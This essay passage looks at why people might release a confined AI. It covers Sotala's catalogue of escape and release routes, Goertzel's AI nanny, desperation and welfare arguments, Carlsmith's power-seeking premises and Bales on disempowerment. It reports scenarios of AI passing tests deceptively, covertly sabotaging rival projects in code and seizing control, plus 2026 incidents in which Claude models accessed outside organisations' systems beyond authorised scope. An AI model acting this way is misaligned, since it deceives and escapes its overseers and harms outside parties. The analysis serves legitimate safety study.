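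De Garis himself was torn. He feared that the war would kill his grandchildren, yet he was directing a four-year project in China to build an artificial brain from 15,000 small neural networks. At the end of his talks he asked the audience whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe people out, and usually between 40% and 60% said yes. People who attend such talks are hardly typical, and raising a hand did not commit them to anything, but the result suggests that the Cosmist view can attract more than a few eccentrics.

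The roboticist Hans Moravec was more cheerful. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) compared the best robots of the time to simple invertebrates and thought that a thousandfold increase in computing power could produce machines as competent as reptiles within the decade. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) described intelligent machines as "children of our minds" that would share our goals and values, so we would want them to surpass us.

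In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec also suggested using taxes on companies to pay pensions to workers as robots replaced them, starting with the oldest and lowering the retirement age until it reached birth. The Futurist (1999) reported his prediction that humanity would enter a long and comfortable retirement from about 2050, though perhaps with the status of pets or animals in a nature reserve. The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought Moravec's earlier book, *Mind Children*, was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

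Moravec's comparison with children assumes that the machines would share our values, which is the point most in dispute. Parents are glad when their children surpass them partly because they have had twenty years to see what kind of people their children are. His pension plan also requires someone to be able to tax the robot companies after the robots have become much more intelligent than humans.

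### Whether confining an AI could wrong it

A person might also release an AI for the AI's own sake. In *The Machine Question* (2012), the philosopher David Gunkel asked whether machines could have moral claims on people. The usual method is to pick a morally important property, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer, and check whether the machine has it. Gunkel objected that philosophers can't agree on what these properties are, and that nobody can observe them directly in another being. He was drawn to the idea that moral standing depends on how we respond to others as well as on their inner properties, but he didn't answer his question with a simple yes or no.

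Sotala applied this to confinement. He suggested that designers might come to see an AI as something like their child and feel that it deserved to act freely, even if they knew it could not suffer. Gunkel's question does not by itself lead to the conclusion that an AI should be released. A tiger can suffer, and most people think it wrong to torment one, but they still want it behind a fence. If a confined AI had moral claims, its keepers might owe it better conditions, or perhaps should not have built it.

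People can nevertheless form such convictions about quite limited systems. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient and that Google should ask for its consent before experimenting on it. He put LaMDA in touch with a lawyer. Google rejected his claims and dismissed him the next month. Lemoine published conversations with the model and did not release the model, but he risked his job for its supposed interests.

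### The AI nanny

Goertzel wanted to give an AI power for everyone's benefit. He thought nobody could halt technological progress, that it would let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that governments were too slow to monitor it. He also thought people needed time to prepare for the "Singularity", when machines far smarter than people would transform the world. An AI nanny would protect them in the meantime.

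It would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots, with connections to factories, buildings and self-driving cars. Goertzel proposed to limit it through its programmed goals:

- It would strongly resist changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence.
- It would work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would block any technology that threatened this work.
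- It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
- It would listen to thoughtful people who told it that it was misinterpreting its goals.
- It would hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

At the handover, Goertzel's AI nanny would put another AI in charge rather than leave people to govern themselves. He hoped that people would use the two centuries before then to work out what that AI should be like. His journal paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considered a nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever, although in 2011 he had called a permanent limit on technology undesirable.

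Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that programming a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI, according to *Nanny AI*, an entry in LessWrong's reference pages. Goertzel thought the nanny would be much easier, because its makers would not have to preserve its goals while it rewrote itself into something vastly more intelligent. That is fair, but they would still have to state the goals correctly. A nanny that strongly resisted changing its goals would keep a mistaken goal as firmly as a good one. Goertzel relied on the nanny's willingness to listen, but admitted that it might misinterpret the instruction to listen too. He wrote only "Oops" about the possibility that someone would notice a fatal flaw soon after the launch.

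He explained that the nanny could stop people from building a rival, much as a person could supervise a room full of chimpanzees. This comparison also weakens his argument, because people would then be no more able to check the nanny than the chimpanzees are to check their supervisor.

Someone would also have to install the AI nanny, and Goertzel thought the most powerful governments might cooperate to do it or one group might act without asking anyone else. He preferred an open, international project, partly to reduce the risk that the developers would give themselves a secret override. Readers pointed out that someone else might finish a less benevolent AI first, so the nanny's builders would also be in a race.

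Goertzel called the plan odious, but compared it to government, which he disliked but thought necessary. He never came to favour simply stopping AI development, and in *Don’t Shut Down AI Development — Open It Up For Real* (Goertzel, 2023) he criticised a proposal to pause work on more powerful language models. His nanny shows that a kind motive can lead people to give an AI very broad power. A trading firm gives its software access to a few markets, but an AI meant to protect all of humanity needs access to nearly everything, because it can't prevent dangers that it can't see or reach.

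### Confidence that the AI is safe

Most people who release an AI don't think they are taking a serious risk. Sotala distinguished between confidence that a system is too weak to do much harm and confidence that it has good values.

Developers who think their system is too weak to do serious harm are usually right. In March 2016 Microsoft tested a chatbot called Tay and then put it on Twitter. Users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. The company had misjudged the risk, but the system could do nothing worse than post offensive text. Developers learn from many such releases that mistakes do little harm, and somebody has to notice when systems become capable enough that this is no longer true.

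Confidence in an AI's values is harder to justify. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, argued in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023) that an AI that understands what its examiners want to hear could pass their tests whatever its real aims. He compared the problem to Shakespeare's *King Lear*, in which the king divides his realm according to how well his daughters profess their love. Lear's daughters changed their behaviour once they had power over him, and he had no safe way to test for that beforehand.

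A system that passes even honest tests may still carry a lot of risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, modelled tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of causing a catastrophe. Suppose its builders think this risk is equally likely to be 10%, 20% or 80%, and that it stays the same between tests. The chance of passing three tests in a row is then 73%, 51% or 0.8%. Three passes almost rule out the worst case, but the expected risk is still about 15%. Bostrom noted that such tests are better at identifying terrible systems than at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one.

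He often found it best to develop the AI quickly and then hold it back, usually for months or a few years, while researchers studied the finished system. Confinement would then be a step toward release, and if it went well, people would be confident enough to end it.

If the builders are right that their AI is safe, releasing it does no harm and may do a great deal of good. But builders who are wrong can feel just as sure. When several groups have similar systems, the most optimistic is likely to release first, and it is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

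In 2020, when extreme caution still seemed plausible to him, Miller co-wrote a paper on AI that only exchanges messages with people. By 2023 he expected developers to put superintelligent AI online soon after it became commercially viable.

### Desperation

In *Singularity Rising* (2012), Miller pointed out that people close to death, or on the losing side of a war, might free an AI they knew was dangerous. Sotala explained that this would be rational if they cared mainly about their own survival and preferred a small chance of rescue to near-certain death.

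Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of surviving the year and the power to release a confined AI. There is a 10% chance that the AI finds a cure, a 20% chance that it kills everyone, and a 70% chance that it makes no difference. Releasing it raises the patient's chance of survival from 1% to 10.7%, because the risk of catastrophe removes only a fifth of the original 1% chance. Everyone else faces a 20% risk of death and gains nothing. Among eight billion people, the release causes 1.6 billion expected deaths and saves about a tenth of one expected life.

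The bet is rational only for a very selfish patient. Someone who cared half as much about a single healthy grandchild as about themselves should refuse, because half of the 20% risk to the grandchild is 10%, slightly more than the 9.7 percentage points the patient gains. Most dying people care about someone that much, and very few control an AI laboratory.

A government losing a war is a more realistic case, because it may have the technology and its leaders may expect prison or execution. Germany made this kind of gamble in January 1917, when it decided to resume unrestricted submarine warfare. Its leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war, but they feared they would lose a long war anyway. The United States declared war in April, and Germany lost.

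Ageing may also give leaders a reason to hurry in peacetime. Miller suggested that older politicians might push for superintelligence despite a substantial risk of extinction, hoping it would extend their lives. He later faced the problem himself after a stroke at 57. In *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, he described opposing AI progress while needing it for his recovery. Doctors had offered him a risky radiation treatment, but he leaned towards waiting, partly because AI might soon lead to safer treatments and partly because it might kill everyone first. His interest in a cure did not make him support the race, though his death was far from certain.

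Bostrom extended the argument from the dying to everyone. He compared superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, the condition being ordinary mortality. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400 by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it with a risk *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on how many years people gain:

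| Years left without superintelligence | Break-even risk if it adds 20 years | Break-even risk if life expectancy becomes 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 40 | 33% | 97% |
| 60 | 25% | 96% |

The dying and the young have very different interests if the gain is 20 years, but if it is more than a thousand years, almost everyone has the same reason to gamble as Miller's desperate patient. These figures compare launching immediately with never launching, but Bostrom's other models often favour waiting for more safety work. He considered only people alive now and wrote that his analysis did not by itself imply any particular policy.

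In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objected that the calculation leaves out future generations, whom many people care about, and that few would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also wanted informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. The need for consent seems the strongest objection, because a patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life. De Garis's audiences were more willing to gamble than Häggström expects, but they were not choosing for everyone else.

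### Succession, welfare and personhood in 2025 and 2026

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is now the best-known defender of AI succession. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that nobody can speak for humanity as a whole, that researchers will discover how intelligence works, and that they won't stop at the human level. He expects the most intelligent beings to gain resources and power over time, so he considers succession by AI or AI-enhanced people inevitable. He thinks people can choose to regard these successors as their offspring and take pride in them. His argument for inevitability depends largely on a failure to cooperate, so it would be much weaker if governments reached an agreement.

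Other advocates care more about which AI takes over. To them, an AI that replaced humanity only to make paperclips would be a disaster. The podcast host Daniel Faggella asks his guests how to define and create a "worthy successor" to humanity, and Goertzel discussed the future of AGI with him in *Regulating AGI May Do More Harm Than Good*.

Research on AI welfare starts from a more modest claim. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that some AI systems might realistically be conscious or have interests of their own in the near future, and that companies should start assessing this. Anthropic announced a research programme on the subject in April 2025, and in August it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, which gives them a little more freedom but no power over people.

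Long, Sebo and Toni Sims addressed the conflict with confinement in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025). They observed that safety researchers constrain, deceive and watch AI systems in ways that would raise serious ethical questions if done to a person. They found a moderately strong tension between safety and welfare, but they recommended looking for measures that serve both and did not conclude that anyone should set AI systems free.

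Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, warned in an August 2025 essay that people would campaign for rights and even citizenship for AI that merely seems conscious. To prevent this, he urged companies to build AI "for people; not to be a person".

Pope Leo XIV had a different objection. In October 2026 he warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. He said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. He also thought that many of the right ethical principles were already known, and that the world now needed institutions, especially international ones, to apply them.

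The Pope's concern about responsibility applies whether or not a machine can feel anything. If an AI counted as a legal person, a company could blame it, much as companies have blamed human operators. Welfare researchers could agree that people must answer for what an AI does and still think that people could mistreat it. The law already protects animals from cruelty without making them legal persons or letting their owners blame them for damage.

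### When few people have the motive

Misplaced confidence is the most worrying of these motives because it is the most common. A developer needs no unusual beliefs to think a product is safe. Desperate leaders, Cosmists, and people who want to free an AI for its own sake are much rarer, so their importance depends on how many groups can build or obtain a dangerous system.

If only a handful of companies can build such an AI, a believer needs real authority in one of them. That is possible. Elon Musk has said that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "speciesist" for putting humanity ahead of digital life. But even a founder needs engineers and investors, many of whom would object to a plan to replace them. De Garis listed commercial and military demand among the forces behind the Cosmists, so believers may depend on people with ordinary motives to pay for the machine.

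Obtaining a finished AI system is much easier than building one. In April 2023 an anonymous user told AutoGPT, the program that turned a language model into an agent, to destroy humanity. The result, called ChaosGPT, searched the internet for nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter. It was harmless because the model was weak, but it took only one person, playing a joke, to give it that goal. If developers publish a far more capable model for anyone to copy, its safety will depend on its least careful users.

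Whether one release is enough depends on how quickly the AI could become more powerful than everyone else. Miller's *Singularity Rising* allowed that an AI might go from human level to overwhelming superiority within weeks or even hours. In the book, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that one AI could overtake the rest of the world combined so quickly. He compared the idea to a James Bond villain whose few assistants on a private island out-invent every weapons laboratory on Earth. Miller accepted that an AI only slightly brighter than the mathematician John von Neumann would have no chance of doing so.

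If Hanson is right, the rest of the world could probably contain one freed AI by using other AI systems that are at least as capable. Those systems would have to stay under human control, and their owners would have to notice the danger in time.

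## Kaj Sotala's catalogue of routes and the limits of confinement

By 2012 several researchers had worked out how a laboratory might keep a powerful AI under control. Sotala's catalogue began as an account of how such plans could fail even if the technology worked.

### What confinement promised

Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed the main proposals in their survey. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had borrowed from computer security in a 2012 paper to define the confinement problem as holding an AGI in an environment from which it cannot communicate without authorisation. He ranked the options from unrestricted conversation to complete silence and recommended a middle level, at which people ask only "safe questions", meaning those they could have answered without the AGI. For example, a researcher with two possible cures for cancer could ask which one to pursue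 first. The researcher could have found the better cure eventually, so the AGI only saves time, though this is less reassuring if the researcher never tests the other cure.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers discussed building an AGI inside a simulated world, where people could watch its behavior before deciding whether to let it out. He noted that a perfectly "leakproof" simulation would be useless, because people have to observe the simulated world to learn anything from it, and once they do, information has come out and affected them.

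In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, all at Oxford, looked for ways to catch a deceptive AGI early. Its operators could mix in questions whose answers they already knew, leave something valuable where it was forbidden to go, or give the same problem to several different AGIs and compare the answers.

Sotala and Yampolskiy described a consensus that outside restraints might gain time with less advanced systems but would be useless against an AI far more intelligent than people.

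The proposals also assume that the people confining the AI want to keep it confined. Yampolskiy's researcher asks only safe questions, even when the answer to an unsafe one would be worth a lot of money, and Chalmers's observers wait until they are satisfied with what they see in the simulation before releasing the AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that an AGI is more useful to its developers when it can act freely, which makes it less likely that all developers will restrain theirs.

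### How the catalogue grew

The survey came out in a journal on 19 December 2014. It treats release mainly as an objection to oracles, under the heading "Oracles are likely to be released". It already includes most of the motives for release. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that an oracle could be a useful step towards a safe AGI but not a solution.

In 2016 Sotala turned this objection into a tree that covers any confined AI. He made release a main branch alongside escape and added confidence in the AI's safety to the motives for release. His 2018 book chapter extended the tree again. His summary of it includes release by criminals or terrorists and splits confidence into two kinds.

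The table below lists his routes, with examples of what might block each one. The examples are not his.

| Route to autonomy | What might block it |
|---|---|
| Escape by manipulating people | Fewer people in contact with the AI, and better training for them |
| Escape through a technical weakness | Better computer security |
| Release for profit or to keep up with rivals | A law that binds all the competitors |
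| Release by criminals or terrorists | Protection against theft, and limits on who can obtain the AI |
| Release on ethical or philosophical grounds | A rule that several people must agree |
| Release in desperation | Control by people who are not in danger themselves |
| Release because people think the AI is too weak or has good values | Independent tests |
| The AI stays confined but decides in practice | Reviewers with the time, skill and authority to disagree |

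Stronger confinement helps mainly against escape. It also gives some protection against criminals, because the measures that keep an AI inside a laboratory can often stop thieves from getting in. It helps less against the other routes, which depend on what people want or believe.

One of his scenarios shows how an AI might gain control without leaving its box. Google begins to follow an AI's strategic advice and becomes richer and more influential. The advice eventually leads Google into increasingly questionable actions, but by then the company is too powerful for anyone to stop. The AI also writes hard-to-understand code that secretly sabotages other organisations' AI projects. Empty approval explains why Google's managers would accept the advice. The sabotage also requires the AI to have aims of its own and to hide them in code that Google agrees to run.

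### Karnofsky's complaint about conjunctions

Sotala wrote the 2016 series in reply to critics who criticized arguments about AI risk for relying on long chains of events. He didn't name them, but Karnofsky had made this kind of complaint in 2012, when he called the Singularity Institute's scenario "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears at first glance".

The complaint is serious because the probabilities in a chain multiply. If a story needs five steps, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 17% chance. If a critic shows that one step has only a 10% chance, the total falls to 2.4%.

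Karnofsky mainly disputed the assumption of a sudden jump from specialised programs to AGI. He thought specialised programs might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory of Friendly AI from 2012 would be useless. He also suspected that good behaviour might come with intelligence, because programmers tend to call a program intelligent only when it does what they want. For example, people could judge the intelligence of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, only by whether it helped them. He was more than 90% confident that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up looking meaningless or unimportant.

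Sotala's catalogue has a good answer to the point about a sudden jump, because it includes the gradual transfer of tasks to AI, which needs no jump. In the first post of the series, Sotala described three ways an AI could jump ahead. Someone might discover the right software when powerful hardware was already cheap and plentiful, machines might design faster machines, or they might design more intelligent ones. He later agreed with the critics that a single detailed scenario carries "lots of burdensome details".

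Sotala had a much weaker answer to the point that the programs people find useful may also be the ones that behave well. If they are, releasing them does little harm, whatever the motive. The routes in the tree explain how an AI could become free to act, but not why it would then do something terrible.

### Adding up the routes

Suppose there are four routes to a free AI and each has a 10% chance of happening. If the routes are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 34%. A critic who rules out one route only lowers this to about 27%.

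If the four routes overlap completely, so that they all happen in the same circumstances or not at all, the total is just 10%. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since all the routes require somebody to build an AI that is worth releasing. In the next table, each route always has an overall chance of 10%, but the routes depend to different degrees on a condition they share:

| Chance of the shared condition | Chance of each route if the condition holds | Chance of at least one route | The same after ruling out one route |
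|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 24% |
| 20% | 50% | 19% | 18% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Blocking one route helps less the more the routes have in common, but halving the chance of the condition they share always halves the total risk. Someone who worries about all of Sotala's routes might therefore do more good by delaying the first dangerous AI, or by reducing the number of groups that can build one, than by blocking any single route.

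A long list of routes can also make an outcome seem more likely than it is. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described how people tend to judge an event more likely when someone spells out the different ways it could happen. Sotala's posts give no probabilities for the routes, so readers have to guard against this effect themselves.

The number of groups matters at least as much as the number of routes. If 20 groups each have a powerful AI and each independently has a 5% chance of releasing it, the chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The other groups' boxes do not prevent that release, however strong they are. A director could therefore honestly say that the laboratory is 95% certain to keep its AI confined, even though a release somewhere is more likely than not. To bring the overall chance below 10%, every group would have to reduce its own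 chance to about 0.5%.

Real groups watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. In the extreme case, all 20 make the same choice, and there is a 5% chance that they all release their AIs. The average number of releases is still one, the same as if each group independently had a 5% chance of releasing its AI. So if rivals tend to act alike, it is more likely that no AI is released, but any release is also more likely to involve many AIs.

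### From a free AI to a catastrophe

The 64% in this example is only the chance that somebody frees an AI. If there is a 20% chance that the AIs of the time have harmful aims, and a separate 20% chance that they are powerful enough to do catastrophic damage, the chance of a disaster is 64% × 20% × 20%, or about 2.6%.

In his chapter, Sotala made the condition about power easier to meet. Earlier writers had mostly considered an AI that could take over the world. He also counted an AI with a "major strategic advantage", meaning enough power to cause a catastrophe. He defined a catastrophe as serious worldwide damage with ten million or more deaths. Such an AI might only need to excel at biological warfare, attacks on computers or manipulating people.

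An AI might also attack before it was likely to succeed. In a scenario Sotala called "the wars of the desperate AIs", several developers build systems that don't share human values and aren't especially powerful. Many of these systems attack people despite poor odds, because each expects a stronger AI to act first if it waits. They do catastrophic damage before people contain them. The scenario usefully corrects the idea that only a superintelligence could be dangerous, but it takes the systems' harmful aims for granted.

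Even an AI that gains a lot of power does not necessarily take it from people. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) pointed out that "power" can mean the capacity to do things or the ability to control others. If one party gains illegitimate control over another, the other loses power by definition. But one party can gain capacity without others losing power. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and the patients gain too. The standard argument that AI systems will seek power is about capacity, since money and computers help with almost any goal, so it doesn't directly follow that people would lose anything.

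Bales distinguished three ways in which they might:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people can no longer build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

These losses can occur separately. People might live well on an Earth they still controlled while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would then be largely disenfranchised, though many people might not mind much.

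In Bales's analysis, the worst outcomes depend heavily on how broad the AI's goals are. A program that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might have a use for all the world's resources, while one that has to advise on a single share trade within the next minute has little use for them. A firm that hands over its whole business, rather than requesting advice on a trade, will probably set a broad goal such as profit. If the AI really adopts that goal, the kind of delegation that saves managers the most work is also the closest to Bales's dangerous case.

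He doubted that even an ambitious AI would always use force. People would fight back, with the help of whatever AI systems they still controlled, so trade might be safer for the AI and use fewer of its resources. An AI would have a reason to control people only in what he called a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to overpower them but still has something to gain from their work or to fear from their resistance. Outside that zone, people could still suffer if the AI took the land and energy they needed. Karnofsky had similarly wondered in 2012 whether a powerful AI would attack people or negotiate with them.

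Bales ended with ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment, though he did not think all of them had to be true. One is that people will voluntarily hand substantial power to AI systems that pursue goals. He was writing about AI systems that seize power, so he treated delegation as an earlier step that makes a seizure easier. An AI that already manages a company's money and computers would start from a much stronger position than one that just escaped from a laboratory. Bales considered the existing arguments for the more extreme claims speculative and the question unsettled.

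### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, accepted that the argument was a chain and estimated how likely it was. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided it into six premises about the world by 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how gaining power would help them.
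2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do serious harm, for example more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
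6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

He judged each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, which avoids treating connected events as independent. He put the probability of the whole chain at about 5%, called the figure highly unstable, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

Small changes in the probability of each premise have a large effect on the total. If all six premises had the same probability, raising each from about 61% to about 68% would double the total from 5% to 10%.

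In Carlsmith's 2021 argument, people deploy the systems because they have strong incentives to and because the systems look good enough. These reasons correspond to Sotala's release for profit and release out of confidence. None of the argument's six premises mentions a box or an escape. The possibility that people might choose to let an AI act, which Sotala had to argue for in 2016, is part of Carlsmith's main argument.

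The chain also shows how much delegation can matter to the total probability. Suppose again that each premise has a probability of 61%. If people were certain to have strong incentives to deploy such systems, the total would rise from 5% to only about 8%. But if a law or agreement cut the probability of that premise to 6%, the total would fall to about 0.5%. So more evidence that people like to delegate should not make anyone much more worried about this particular chain, while a reliable way to stop them would remove most of its danger.

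Carlsmith's chain and Sotala's tree are compatible, because a single step in a chain can happen in several ways. Sotala's full table likewise lists many ways for an AI to become autonomous and many ways for it to become capable, but a catastrophe needs both. More routes can bring the probability of one step closer to 100%, but the other steps still lower the overall probability. Karnofsky was therefore right that the argument as a whole is conjunctive, though its step about autonomy is, as Sotala argued, much easier to satisfy than the escape stories suggested.

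### What confinement can still do

Sotala and Yampolskiy still considered confinement worth developing as a first line of defence. They suggested ready-made confinement software that would be cheap and easy to use. A team that created an AGI unexpectedly might not have spent much on security, and its AGI might still be weak enough for simple confinement to work. They also worried that teams would run the basic software and believe they had done their duty.

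Confinement can also protect other people while developers test an AI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four security tests that lacked this protection because a configuration error had connected Claude models to the internet. The models, which had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations.

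In other tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as it normally did at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The Institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

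In both cases the connection to the internet was already open, so the models did not have to break out. The configuration error doesn't fit Sotala's tree very well, since nobody chose to release the AI and it did not have to find a way out. Working isolation should have prevented the harm to outsiders in all these tests, and it would have burdened the testers fairly little. Confinement is most practical in situations like this, where nobody earns much by letting the AI out.

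In everyday use, by contrast, customers pay for AI that can reach their files, e-mail and software. In 2016 Sotala observed that AI researchers did not confine their systems, which was reasonable given how limited the systems were, and that many systems were connected directly to the internet. He hoped that safeguards would come as the systems became more general. Developers have since added many safeguards but have also put general systems into wide use.

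Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how one developer relies on several safeguards rather than complete confinement. Anthropic uses sandboxing, which means running a model in an isolated part of a computer system, along with monitoring, reviews of code changes and protection against theft of the model. The company also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

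Karnofsky had helped to write an earlier assessment of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). He and his co-authors concluded that the models in use in summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Karnofsky, who in 2012 had wanted AI that left every action to a person, was by then helping to judge whether AI already in use was safe enough.

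Outside reviewers were less satisfied with the evidence in the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or on training that gave the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

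Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much more private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it published in November. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low for the models of 15 July, but thought these models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If the models' limitations are the main reason for the low risk, that reason will weaken as the models improve. Anthropic would then depend more on its monitoring and on being right about what its models are trying to do.
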